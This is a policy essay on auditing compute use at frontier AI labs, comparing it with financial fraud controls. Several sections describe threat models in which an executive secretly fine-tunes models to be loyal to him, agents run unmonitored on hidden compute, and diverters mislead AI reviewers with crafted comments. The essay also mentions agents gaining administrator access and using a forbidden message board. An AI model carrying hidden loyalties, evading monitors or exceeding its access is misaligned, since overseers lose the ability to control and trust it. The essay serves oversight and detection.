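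Fleet growth matters about as much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, and thinks another fourfold increase is likely in 2026. In a fleet of 6.8 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% would be 6,800 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks instead of nearly six months. An auditor who reports the same percentage error every year therefore overlooks more computing power each time, and should also report the error in chip-hours.

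### Training a model from scratch

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 347 million chip-hours, or 28% of the example fleet for a month. With 1% of the fleet, it would take two years and four months, and the resulting model would be badly out of date. With 6%, it would take less than five months.

A developer normally needs much more compute than the final training run uses. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says that experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run, because it has to know that its methods work. *It's All Training* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of a small project's compute. The project used 16,044 H100-hours on its cluster. It used 6,145 of them to produce the final training data and the remaining 62% for exploratory development.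 Those hours don't include the project's roughly 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A diverter inside a frontier lab could skip much of the exploration by copying the company's methods, so the compute used in the final training run may be a fair estimate of what he needs. An outsider with a rival programme would need compute for both the exploration and the final run.

Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Assuming a Huawei 950 is half as fast as an H100, 200,000 of them are equivalent to 100,000 H100s, almost exactly 6% of the example fleet. Liang had a reason to give a high number. Even so, an auditor who can't rule out a hidden programme of that size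 could be missing a serious competitor.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is far cheaper. It takes 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Current prices for newer chips are higher. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's price of $14.208 an hour for an Nvidia B200. If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, and the run costs about $39 million.

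Many companies could pay that openly. For a model of this size, then, a frontier lab is attractive to a diverter because of its trained models, not its chips.

### Changing a model or running copies of it

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Someone with the weights can use the model, or train it further on new material, without repeating the enormous original training run.

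The published figures for further training come from small models. *EngGPT2* reports about 235,000 GPU-hours for pre-training and about 4,000 for post-training. At an average of €2 an hour, post-training cost about €8,000 of the €500,000 total. At *EngGPT2*'s ratio of 1.7%, post-training a model the size of Grok 4 would take 5.9 million chip-hours, which 0.5% of the example fleet could supply in a month. Frontier developers may use a much larger share for post-training, since they now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

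That is enough compute for a complete post-training run, and altering a finished model can take much less. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses a trillion parameters on each token (the real numbers are secret), training it on another billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That comes to about 4,200 chip-hours, or $8,300 at $2 an hour. The hypothetical 300-chip project could finish it in 14 hours.

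Customer prices give a rough estimate of the cost of running copies. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, or 4.3 million a day, and reads ten times as many, nine-tenths of them from a cache of text the model has already processed. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6-sol as $10 per million tokens written, $2 per million read and $0.20 per million read from the cache. At those prices, the agent would cost about $60 a day. An H100 at $2 an hour costs $48 a day, so each agent would occupy about 1.2 H100s, and probably fewer because customer prices cover more than the chips.

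On that estimate, 0.1% of the fleet could run about 1,400 agents, slightly more than the number that used the forbidden message board at OpenAI in July 2026. One percent could run about 14,000, nearly half as many as Anthropic has working internally. That many agents could be very useful to whoever controlled them. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that the model takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews.

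The number of agents per chip is also rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continue, the same chips will run about 77% more agents after another year.

| Private use | Chip-hours | Share of the fleet for 30 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Needs the company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of Grok 4 | 347 million | 28% | $694 million | No |
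| Training a model at the EU threshold | 6.9 million | 0.6% | $14 million | No |
| Complete post-training at *EngGPT2*'s ratio | 5.9 million | 0.5% | $12 million | Yes |
| Running 1,000 agents for 30 days | 0.9 million | 0.07% | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Further training on a billion tokens | 4,200 | 0.0003% | $8,300 | Yes |

Protecting the weights therefore makes compute accounting more useful. Someone who diverts compute but can't get the weights has to train a model from scratch, and training one good enough to matter would use a lot of chips for a long time. If the weights are easy to reach, the cheapest use in the table costs less than buying a good laptop for each member of a small team, which is too little to show up in any compute total.

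Regulators face the same problem when they decide what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute used to develop a model, including compute used before the latest version, and notes that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning. Under that rule, a privately altered copy of a frontier model counts for as much compute as the original, well above any threshold. The rule is sensible for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but an auditor looking for the alteration has only the few thousand added chip-hours to find.

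### An executive who makes the models loyal to one person

The most serious private use in the literature belongs near the bottom of the table. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. One of their three main concerns is secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve the law and the public but covertly advances the interests of one person or group.

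They think leaders inside AI companies pose the greatest risk. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, a chief executive could direct them to make the next generation loyal to him without anyone else knowing. That generation would design its successors to be loyal too, and those successors might eventually run military equipment. This requires AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote.

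The AI Futures Project has turned the idea into a story set in 2027. The chief executive of a fictional company has private access to a model that never refuses a request. He uses copies of it to train the company's existing models further, so that the next model secretly works for him. The copies need access to computing clusters and data, but the story doesn't specify how much compute.

The scenario makes demanding assumptions: developers have learned to give models the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals a model has, one company is well ahead of the rest, and the person running it wants power. The team's members put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves. These are guesses, and the tenfold range suggests how little anyone knows.

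The compute needed is less speculative, because the story involves only further training and running some copies. Even if the training took a thousand times as much computing as the billion-token example, it would use 4.2 million chip-hours. That is 0.3% of the example fleet for a month, or a twentieth of a 6% error. No compute would need to be diverted if the change happened during a training run that the company had approved anyway.

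The executive would not need to divert any more compute after altering the model. The company would run the altered model on approved chips for its own staff and customers, so most of the harm would come from compute that had not been diverted and that the accounts recorded correctly.

### Why they still want compute use reported

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask AI companies to share information on who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that more people can notice illegitimate use and act on it. Under the proposal, companies would give the details of sensitive uses, such as military work and AI research, to trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version. The information would also go to government officials, legislators from all major parties, expert bodies and many of the companies' own employees. Independent auditors would check that it was accurate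 and that the redactions were justified.

That request is broader than a table of percentages. Disclosing who uses compute and for what could expose a chief executive with a private team of AI researchers, even if the team used very little compute. The AI Futures Project also names transparency as the first step, so that the government and the public can see what is happening inside the companies. It says oversight of employees has to be tamper-proof by the time AI systems can conceal their goals.

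Compute reporting is more directly relevant to another of Forethought's concerns, that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They might use it to design weapons, break into computer systems or plan a takeover, and the amount of compute they had would matter. Forethought expects that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a model as capable as a human expert. A group that wanted to outwork a government's own experts would need to run very many copies for months, and that much inference would be hard to hide from honest accounting. The AI Futures Project also warns that a select few may get disproportionate access to the best models or to "the compute to run them".

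Even so, a small percentage may be enough. If a company could run a billion copies, 0.1% of its compute would run a million.

### Does a limit of a few percent matter?

The best argument for limiting undetected compute is that it keeps secret projects from competing with a company's declared work. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a secret programme has to grow too or fall behind. If auditors could hold it to 1% of the company's chips, its largest model would be years behind the company's own. Under that limit, a company that had promised to slow down could not secretly continue at full speed, and an executive could not train a rival to the company's best model from scratch.

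This case is much weaker at 6%. By the calculation above, such a programme could train a model the size of Grok 4 in under five months. Dean and Larsen estimate that even their 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year. If a company can make that much progress with 15%, another 6% in secret is worth having. Compute accounting with a 6% error would rule out a secret programme as large as the company's own, but not one as large as a smaller competitor's.

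As Lifland points out, a company can use hidden compute to get around safeguards as well as limits. It could monitor its AI agents on every chip the auditors know about but not on the rest. A lower limit on undetected compute therefore reduces the number of unmonitored agents, but even 0.1% of the fleet could run 1,400 agents, which is too many to leave unmonitored.

Governments have begun to worry about amounts of that size. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. That limit is less than half of the 1,700 chips in 0.1% of the example fleet, though the rule is about national competition rather than misuse inside a company.

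The argument against relying on compute limits is that the worst uses need less compute than the accounting error. I find this convincing for secret loyalties, since even if an auditor cut the error from 6% to 0.1%, 1,700 chips would remain unaccounted for, and those could do the billion-token training in two and a half hours. But this doesn't justify ending chip counts, because that would remove the protection against large projects without helping to prevent small ones.

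### Evidence for small jobs

Detecting small jobs requires evidence that doesn't depend on their size. Forethought recommends "alignment audits", in which investigators look for hidden objectives in a model by examining its internal workings and training data, and ideally also the training code, its change history, and the relevant logs. Several people would review all the code, and different teams would control different stages of development. The company would also take a digital fingerprint of each model's weights right after training and keep copies in several safe places, so that anyone could check later whether the weights had changed.

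The fingerprint takes few resources and works equally well whether a change took ten chips or ten thousand. It can't reveal a loyalty already in the model when the company took the fingerprint, so the earlier stages still need the code review and the audit. Forethought concedes that detecting secret loyalties could be very difficult and that auditing methods need more research.

Labs can't easily restrict access to weights. Forethought points out that technical staff frequently fine-tune models for their research, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks the company's rules. A lab that banned fine-tuning would have to stop much of its research, including safety research. Forethought suggests that people should have access to models without safeguards only through a system that records what they do, or with permission from more than one person.

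Auditors could use compute records here by listing every job, however small, that read or changed a frontier model's weights, and asking who had approved it. Dean and Larsen's database would already record the code and datasets each research job used, so a company would only have to add which weights the job loaded and which it saved. Their sample of 30 projects would probably miss a small job because it is weighted towards the projects that use the most compute. Over two weeks, non-capabilities research at 4% of the example fleet would use about 23 million chip-hours, so 30 draws would have about a 0.5% chance of including a 4,200-chip-hour job hidden there.

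A chief executive might try to have such a list altered or discontinued. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove some of the safeguards it proposes, but expects this to be harder when other people already depend on them and when they take up little of researchers' time. It also thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Requiring a second signature on every job that changes the weights may hinder such a leader more than a more accurate count of the company's chips would.

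## Auditing compute and auditing money: what each costs and catches

Companies commonly require a second signature on payments. They have guarded money far longer than they have guarded chips, so their record with money gives some idea of what compute auditing could catch and what it would cost.

### How well companies catch fraud by their own staff

The largest regular study of occupational fraud is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the median time to detection was 12 months. A few very large cases raised the mean loss to almost $1.5 million.

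Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15%, and managers found 13% through their reviews. Staff found about 5% by reconciling accounts, which means comparing two records of the same money. External auditors found 3% at most, although they audited the financial statements of 83% of the victims. They look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a loss of $104,000 is usually far too small to do that.

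Frauds by senior people cost more and last longer.

| Position of the fraudster | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |

Delays like these would be much too long for detecting diverted compute. In eight months, the hypothetical 300-chip project would use about 1.75 million chip-hours, and an executive with 1% of the example fleet could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 17 days. A lab would have to find a large diversion within days or weeks.

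The closest category to compute diversion in ACFE's classification is theft of noncash assets, which includes misusing an employer's property. It occurred in 23% of cases, more than any other way of taking a company's assets, and the median loss was $75,000.

These figures describe the frauds that investigators find and choose to report. Each respondent reported the largest case they had investigated in the period. Since 29% of them had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, the median loss is probably well above that of a typical fraud. The investigation had to be complete, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Frauds that nobody noticed are missing from the survey, so the true median duration may be longer than 12 months.

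ACFE's best-known figure is weaker still, because it is the opinion of fraud investigators and no one has measured it. Its survey respondents estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, which would be $5.5 trillion worldwide. It would be a mistake to infer that a lab loses 5% of its chip-hours.

The survey also compares victims with and without particular controls. The median fraud lasted 8 months and cost $74,000 at organisations that carried out surprise audits, compared with 16 months and $149,000 at those that did not. Software that monitors transactions for anomalies was associated with a similar difference. But part of the gap may come from size or better management, since 52% of the larger organisations carried out surprise audits, compared with only 16% of those with fewer than 100 employees. The comparison may also understate the benefit, because the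 sample excludes companies whose controls prevented fraud altogether.

### What it costs to audit money

Large companies spend little on financial audits relative to their revenue. In the 2024 financial year, the median S&P 500 company paid its external auditor $7.96 million, according to *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving, and Financial Leaders See Room*, a survey by FERF, the research arm of a financial executives' association. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue paid 0.057% of it, and those with $1–5 billion paid 0.116%. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts total audit fees for all companies that report them to the US securities regulator at $18.7 billion in the 2025 financial year.

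Listed companies also pay to run and test their own internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts reliable. KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025) asked 146 participants about their programmes for this work, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made compulsory after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. The average programme cost $2.3 million and took about 15,600 hours. At companies with revenue of $25 billion or more, the average cost was $4.7 million, though only 15 such companies answered that question.

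These figures leave out some costs. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that internal costs are hard to separate from other spending, and that the data may miss time staff spend answering auditors' questions. It also found that when companies lost their exemption from having an auditor test their controls, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the first year.

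A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay about $28.5 million for its external audit at the average rate for large companies. Internal controls would add $4.7 million, bringing the total to roughly $33 million, or 0.07% of revenue.

Auditors keep the cost this low by checking very few payments. They use a sample of transactions to test whether the company's controls work, then rely on those controls for the rest. In KPMG's survey, testing one control took an average of 16 hours. Dividing the average programme's cost by its hours gives about $148 an hour, so one test costs about $2,400. The same approach could work for compute. If an auditor confirms that the scheduler rejects any large job without a recorded approval, they don't have to check every large job for an approval.

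### Three accounting controls and their compute counterparts

In double-entry bookkeeping, staff record every transaction in at least two accounts. If a company buys a server for $300,000 in cash, its equipment account goes up by that amount and its cash account goes down by it. When the two sides don't balance, someone has left out an entry or made an arithmetic mistake. For compute, the scheduler would subtract each chip-hour from the available total and charge it to a project's budget, so an hour with only one entry would show up as an imbalance.

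Double-entry bookkeeping can't detect a transaction that someone has recorded in full under the wrong heading. If a manager buys a laptop for personal use and books it as office equipment, the accounts still balance. Compute accounts also balance when someone logs an unapproved project as an experiment.

Separation of duties means that the person who approves a payment can't also make it and record it. In a lab, one person would approve a project's compute, another would launch the jobs, and neither could edit the logs. Agents that launch jobs need the same restriction, as does anyone with the kind of administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July 2026.

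People can defeat separation of duties by colluding. ACFE found a median loss of $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. AI agents could make collusion easier at a lab, because a single instruction might reach hundreds of them. Giving the approving and launching roles to two copies of the same model would therefore separate the duties only nominally.

Bank reconciliation compares a company's own record of its cash with the bank's statement. An accountant has to explain every difference, including innocent ones such as a cheque that the recipient has not yet cashed. Compute can be checked in a similar way, by comparing the scheduler's records with the cloud provider's bill or an electricity meter. Crashed jobs and faulty logging would cause innocent differences here.

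| Control on money | Compute counterpart | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Every chip-hour leaves the available total and enters a project's budget | A job charged in full under a false description |
| Separation of duties | Different people approve projects, launch jobs and keep the logs | Collusion, or an order from an executive above all of them |
| Bank reconciliation | Scheduler records compared with bills or meters | Misuse of chips that both records show as busy |

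Mandatory holidays are a fourth control that would suit compute. Some companies make staff in sensitive roles take leave so that a colleague has to do their work and may notice unexplained payments. Only 27% of the victims in ACFE's survey required holidays or rotated staff between roles, and the median fraud at those organizations lasted 8 months, compared with 12 at the others. A lab could hand each project's running computing jobs to another engineer for two weeks a year. This would test the jobs better than reading their labels, because the engineer would have to understand them to keep them going.

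### Why compute is easier to trace and harder to interpret

Someone who steals money can keep it for years, move it abroad and spend it on anything. Chip-hours cannot be saved for later or carried out of the building, so a diverter has to use them in a known data centre while the company's equipment is recording. The diverter then takes away the output, such as a trained model or a set of results.

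This gives an auditor of compute some advantages. The number of data centres is limited, each chip can do a limited amount of work in an hour, and a big project needs thousands of chips for weeks. A fraudster can move $100 million in one transfer, but using $100 million worth of compute at $2 per chip-hour would occupy, for example, 10,000 chips for about seven months.

Because compute expires, a company also can't get it back after a diversion. A court can order a thief to return money. NSF recovered bitcoin from a researcher and made a profit on it, but the computer time was gone. Late detection is therefore less useful for diverted compute than for stolen money, unless the company can seize what the diverter made.

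An auditor can also learn more about the purpose of a payment than about the purpose of an internal computing job, which has no outside recipient to question. A payment has a named recipient with its own address, bank account and books, and the auditor can ask that recipient what it supplied. If a company pays a supplier that doesn't exist, a visit or a phone call may be enough to find out.

In 39% of ACFE's cases, fraudsters created false paper documents, and in only 11% did they make no attempt to conceal the fraud. Someone diverting compute at a lab might not need to forge anything, because "experiment" accurately describes many unapproved jobs. Misuse is therefore harder to recognise in a compute audit than in a financial one, though it is easier to trace where the resources went.

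### When a review is worth its cost

Reading a job's code and questioning its owner takes time, so a company can't do it for every job. The economist Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) models a similar problem. An investor funds a project but can't see how much it earned without paying for an inspection, so the project's manager has a reason to underreport its earnings and keep the difference. In the model, if inspections follow a fixed rule, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the investor inspects only when the manager says the project can't cover it. Otherwise the investor is paid in full and has no need to inspect.

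Applied to compute, this suggests looking hardest at projects that used many chip-hours and reported nothing useful. A team that delivers a better model has shown where much of its compute went. Most teams that report failed experiments would be telling the truth, but a team that had diverted compute would say the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because a team can divert a fifth of its chips and still deliver something, and because ambitious research is expected to fail sometimes. Inspections must therefore not become a way of punishing failure.

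Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) models an offender who weighs gains against risks and commits an offence if the gain exceeds the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If a private project is worth $100,000 to an engineer, and losing the job would cost the engineer $1 million in future earnings, any chance of detection above 10% should deter the project. Since detection is expensive and penalties are relatively cheap, Becker's reasoning favours severe penalties and few inspections.

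At a frontier lab, that reasoning works best for ordinary staff. An executive who hopes to gain $1 billion and could lose at most $500 million comes out ahead even if he is certain to be caught. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, so the company has to prevent it from diverting compute rather than rely on penalties. Severe penalties would also deter employees from running unapproved experiments that sometimes help the company.

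A simple rule for deciding which jobs to review combines these considerations. Let *q* be the probability that a job is a diversion, *r* the probability that a reviewer would recognise it, *L* the loss that stopping it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

***q* × *r* × *L* > *c***

Suppose a specialist costs $500,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $250 an hour. If each review takes four hours, *c* is $1,000. Suppose also that one job in 100 is a diversion, the reviewer recognises half of the diversions, a chip-hour is worth $2, and the review takes place as the job starts. The expected saving for a job of *h* chip-hours is then 0.01 × 0.5 × $2 × *h*, or one cent per chip-hour, so a review saves more than it costs when the job exceeds 100,000 chip-hours.

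A single job on 300 chips passes that point in two weeks. If the same project were split into 38 jobs of eight chips each, each job would take about 17 months to reach it. The next table shows how quickly the cost of a review shrinks relative to the cost of the job as jobs get larger. Its first row uses the average job on Meta's research clusters, which is 37.5 GPU-hours (150 million GPU-hours divided by 4 million jobs).

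| Job | Chip-hours | Value at $2 an hour | $1,000 review as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average job on Meta's clusters | 37.5 | $75 | 1,333% |
| Eight chips for a week | 1,344 | $2,688 | 37% |
| 300 chips for 30 days | 216,000 | $432,000 | 0.2% |
| Training run at the EU threshold | 6.9 million | $14 million | 0.007% |

Large jobs may take longer to understand, but even a week-long review costing $10,000 would add less than 0.1% to the cost of the training run in the last row. Reviewing the average small job would cost 13 times as much as the job.

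Anyone who knows a fixed size limit can evade it by staying below it. Townsend also considered random inspection, which can work better than a fixed rule. If a lab reviewed one in 100 of its eight-chip, week-long jobs, the cost would average $10 a job, or 0.4% of the job's value. If a project submitted 38 such jobs a week for eight weeks, or 304 in all, and reviewers recognised half of the diversions they saw, the lab would have a 78% chance of catching at least one. By Becker's reasoning, that is more than enough to deter the engineer in the example, even though most individual reviews would lose money.

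The loss also includes any harm done with the compute. The further training on a billion tokens described in the previous section uses only $8,300 worth of compute, so the chip-hour rule would exempt it from review. But suppose one such job in 100,000 secretly altered a frontier model to serve one person, causing $1 billion of harm. If the reviewer would recognise half of these alterations, each review would be worth $5,000 on average, five times its cost. A lab should therefore review ordinary jobs only above a set size, but review every job that changes a frontier model's weights.

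### A budget for a whole company

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 1% of that is $500 million. A hundred reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, or 0.1% of the compute budget. That share is similar to the 0.07% of revenue that a large company might pay for a financial audit.

The reviewers would pay for themselves if 1% of the compute would otherwise go to unapproved projects and they prevented a tenth of that. If only 0.1% was at risk, they would have to prevent all of it, and the company would do better with a smaller team that reviewed only the largest jobs. Nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth, and the company may not either. It could start with ten reviewers, have them sample jobs at random for a few months, and use what they found to decide whether to hire the other ninety.

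If each review took four hours, 100 people could review 50,000 jobs a year. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 billion buys 25 billion chip-hours. If jobs averaged the same size as those on Meta's clusters, that would be about 667 million jobs, and the reviewers would see fewer than one in 10,000. They would still cover a large part of the compute if they started with the largest jobs.

### How AI reviewers change the cost

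An AI model can read code far faster than a specialist can. If it read 2 million tokens of code, logs and messages about each job and wrote 100,000 tokens of analysis, each review would cost $5 at the GPT-6-sol prices given earlier, without any discount for cached text. A review would then pay for itself at 500 chip-hours instead of 100,000, provided the model recognised diversions as reliably as a specialist. An eight-chip job would use 500 chip-hours in under three days.

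Real investigations have cost more. The review of OpenAI's July incident cost about $300 per transcript, though reconstructing an attack takes much more work than checking whether a job matches its description. At $300 per review, the break-even size would be 30,000 chip-hours.

Even at $5 per job, reviewing all 667 million jobs would cost $3.3 billion, nearly 7% of the compute budget. But many small jobs are near-copies of one another, so the model could review them together. Reviewing them in groups of 100 would cost about $33 million, if each group took no more reading than a single job.

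False alarms could then cost more than the AI. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of the about 6.7 million groups a year, people would have 67,000 false alarms to investigate. That would take more than 100 reviewers and cost $67 million. Halving the false-alarm rate would save as much money as the AI costs.

Financial auditors have not yet seen much benefit from AI. FERF reports that audit firms use it to test accounting entries, find anomalies and choose samples, but its survey respondents were evenly split on whether AI had improved audit quality. In KPMG's survey, only 17% of controls were automated in 2024, down from 21% two years earlier. Compute audits should be easier to automate, because the records are digital from the start and the evidence is mostly code and text, which language models read well.

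An AI reviewer also needs protection from the people and agents it checks. A diverter could write code comments that mislead the model, or test versions of the description on a copy of the same model until one passes. The lab could keep some specialists to repeat a random sample of the AI's reviews, which would also measure the AI's error rate.

### What listed companies already have to do

US law requires listed companies to do something close to compute accounting. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that the Securities Exchange Act requires controls that allow access to assets only as management has authorised. Companies must also compare their asset records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and act on any differences, so a company that owns its chips has to count them.

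Under Rule 13a-15 (eCFR, *Controls and procedures*), internal control includes the prevention or timely detection of "unauthorized acquisition, use or disposition of the issuer's assets". The word "use" means the rule can cover someone who runs a private job on the company's chips, even though they take nothing away. But it covers only unauthorised use that could have a material effect on the financial statements, which means an effect large enough to matter to investors.

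Most diversions would fall short of that. The 300-chip project would use about $5.3 million of compute in a year, or 0.01% of a $50 billion budget. Even a $500 million diversion might leave the financial statements unchanged, because the company would pay the same bill and record it as research spending either way. The figures would be wrong only if the company had misclassified the spending, for example by recording the private project as a cost of serving customers.

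Computing that a company rents by the hour is also a service, so it may not count as the company's asset. A different part of the rule would still apply, because it requires reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. That requirement covers the decision to rent chips better than how staff use them afterwards.

The duty to maintain internal control over financial reporting also starts only once a company has filed, or been required to file, an annual report for the previous year. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, would normally file its first annual report without that duty. After that, management assesses the controls every year, and GAO explains that at larger companies an outside auditor must also report on them. Smaller and newer companies can be exempt from the auditor's report, but new companies qualify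 only if, among other conditions, their annual revenue is below $1.235 billion.

The same rule also requires listed companies, from the beginning, to have controls to ensure that the information required in their filings is complete and reaches their top executives, and to evaluate these controls every quarter. If regulators made compute accounts part of financial disclosures, as the AI Futures Project wants, this duty would cover the accounts no matter how little the diverted compute was worth.

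### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal auditors are better placed than external ones to look at how a company uses its chips. They work for the company but report to its board, and they can examine any risk the board considers important, whether or not it affects the financial statements. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers cover how the companies are run. These checks mostly test particular models or certify particular security practices.

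Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels. Model-level audits test what a model can do, and their results go out of date quickly. System-level audits examine access controls, logging and monitoring, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed. Governance-level audits examine who is allowed to make which decisions and who can override them.

Audits to catch compute diversion by staff or agents belong at the system level, where an auditor would check that logs are complete and that nobody can alter them. Catching diversion by an executive requires an audit at the governance level. At OpenAI, for example, an internal auditor could have told the directors about any shortfall against the 20% pledge.

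Internal auditors need access to sensitive information, which is itself a security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, limiting how long that access lasts, or having auditors work in a sealed environment. They favour having the company employ a chief auditor and bring in outside specialists. For compute, the chief auditor could see the code of every large job, while the specialists would see only the code of the jobs they were reviewing.

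Schuett has warned that an internal auditor's independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. ACFE's fraud survey supports this warning. Respondents blamed a poor example set by leaders for 20% of frauds by owners and executives, and overridden controls for another 20%. An internal auditor whose budget depends on the chief executive would struggle to investigate the chief executive's use of chips, so the board should set the auditor's pay and have the sole power to dismiss the auditor.

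Labs could also make it easier for staff to report diversion they see, since tips uncover more fraud than all auditors combined. The median fraud lasted about 11 months at victim organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report it, compared with 17 months at those without one. A reporting line would be less useful against diversion by AI agents, because there may be no colleague to see it.

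### What AI laws require

Laws written for AI developers are more relevant, but they require descriptions of risk, not accounts of chip use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a company must follow the plan it publishes, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan's contents.

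Developers in California must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets companies submit the summaries confidentially. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents to state whether internal use of a model was involved. A company could meet all these duties without revealing how many chip-hours its internal agents used or who approved them.

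*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) criticises both state laws for having no independent way to verify what companies submit. The regulator gets a summary without the data behind it. SB 53 does protect some employees who report dangers, and this may be its most useful provision for detecting diversion, since tips often expose fraud. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, provided for outside audits, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 left them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

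The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must protect against insider threats and tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. The code also requires them to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal auditors could do this checking, and compute records would be good evidence because an auditor can compare how a company says it used a model internally with records of the chips the model ran on.

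Delaney and colleagues propose a common report for all three sets of rules, describing the means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaviour by AI systems and threats from insiders. The section on insiders would list how many people have each level of access, what the company logs and how it monitors them. It would go to regulators confidentially, because a public version could show a dishonest employee where the gaps are. The company could add the unexplained remainder from its compute accounts in one line.

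The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will be familiar with reconciliation and separation of duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).
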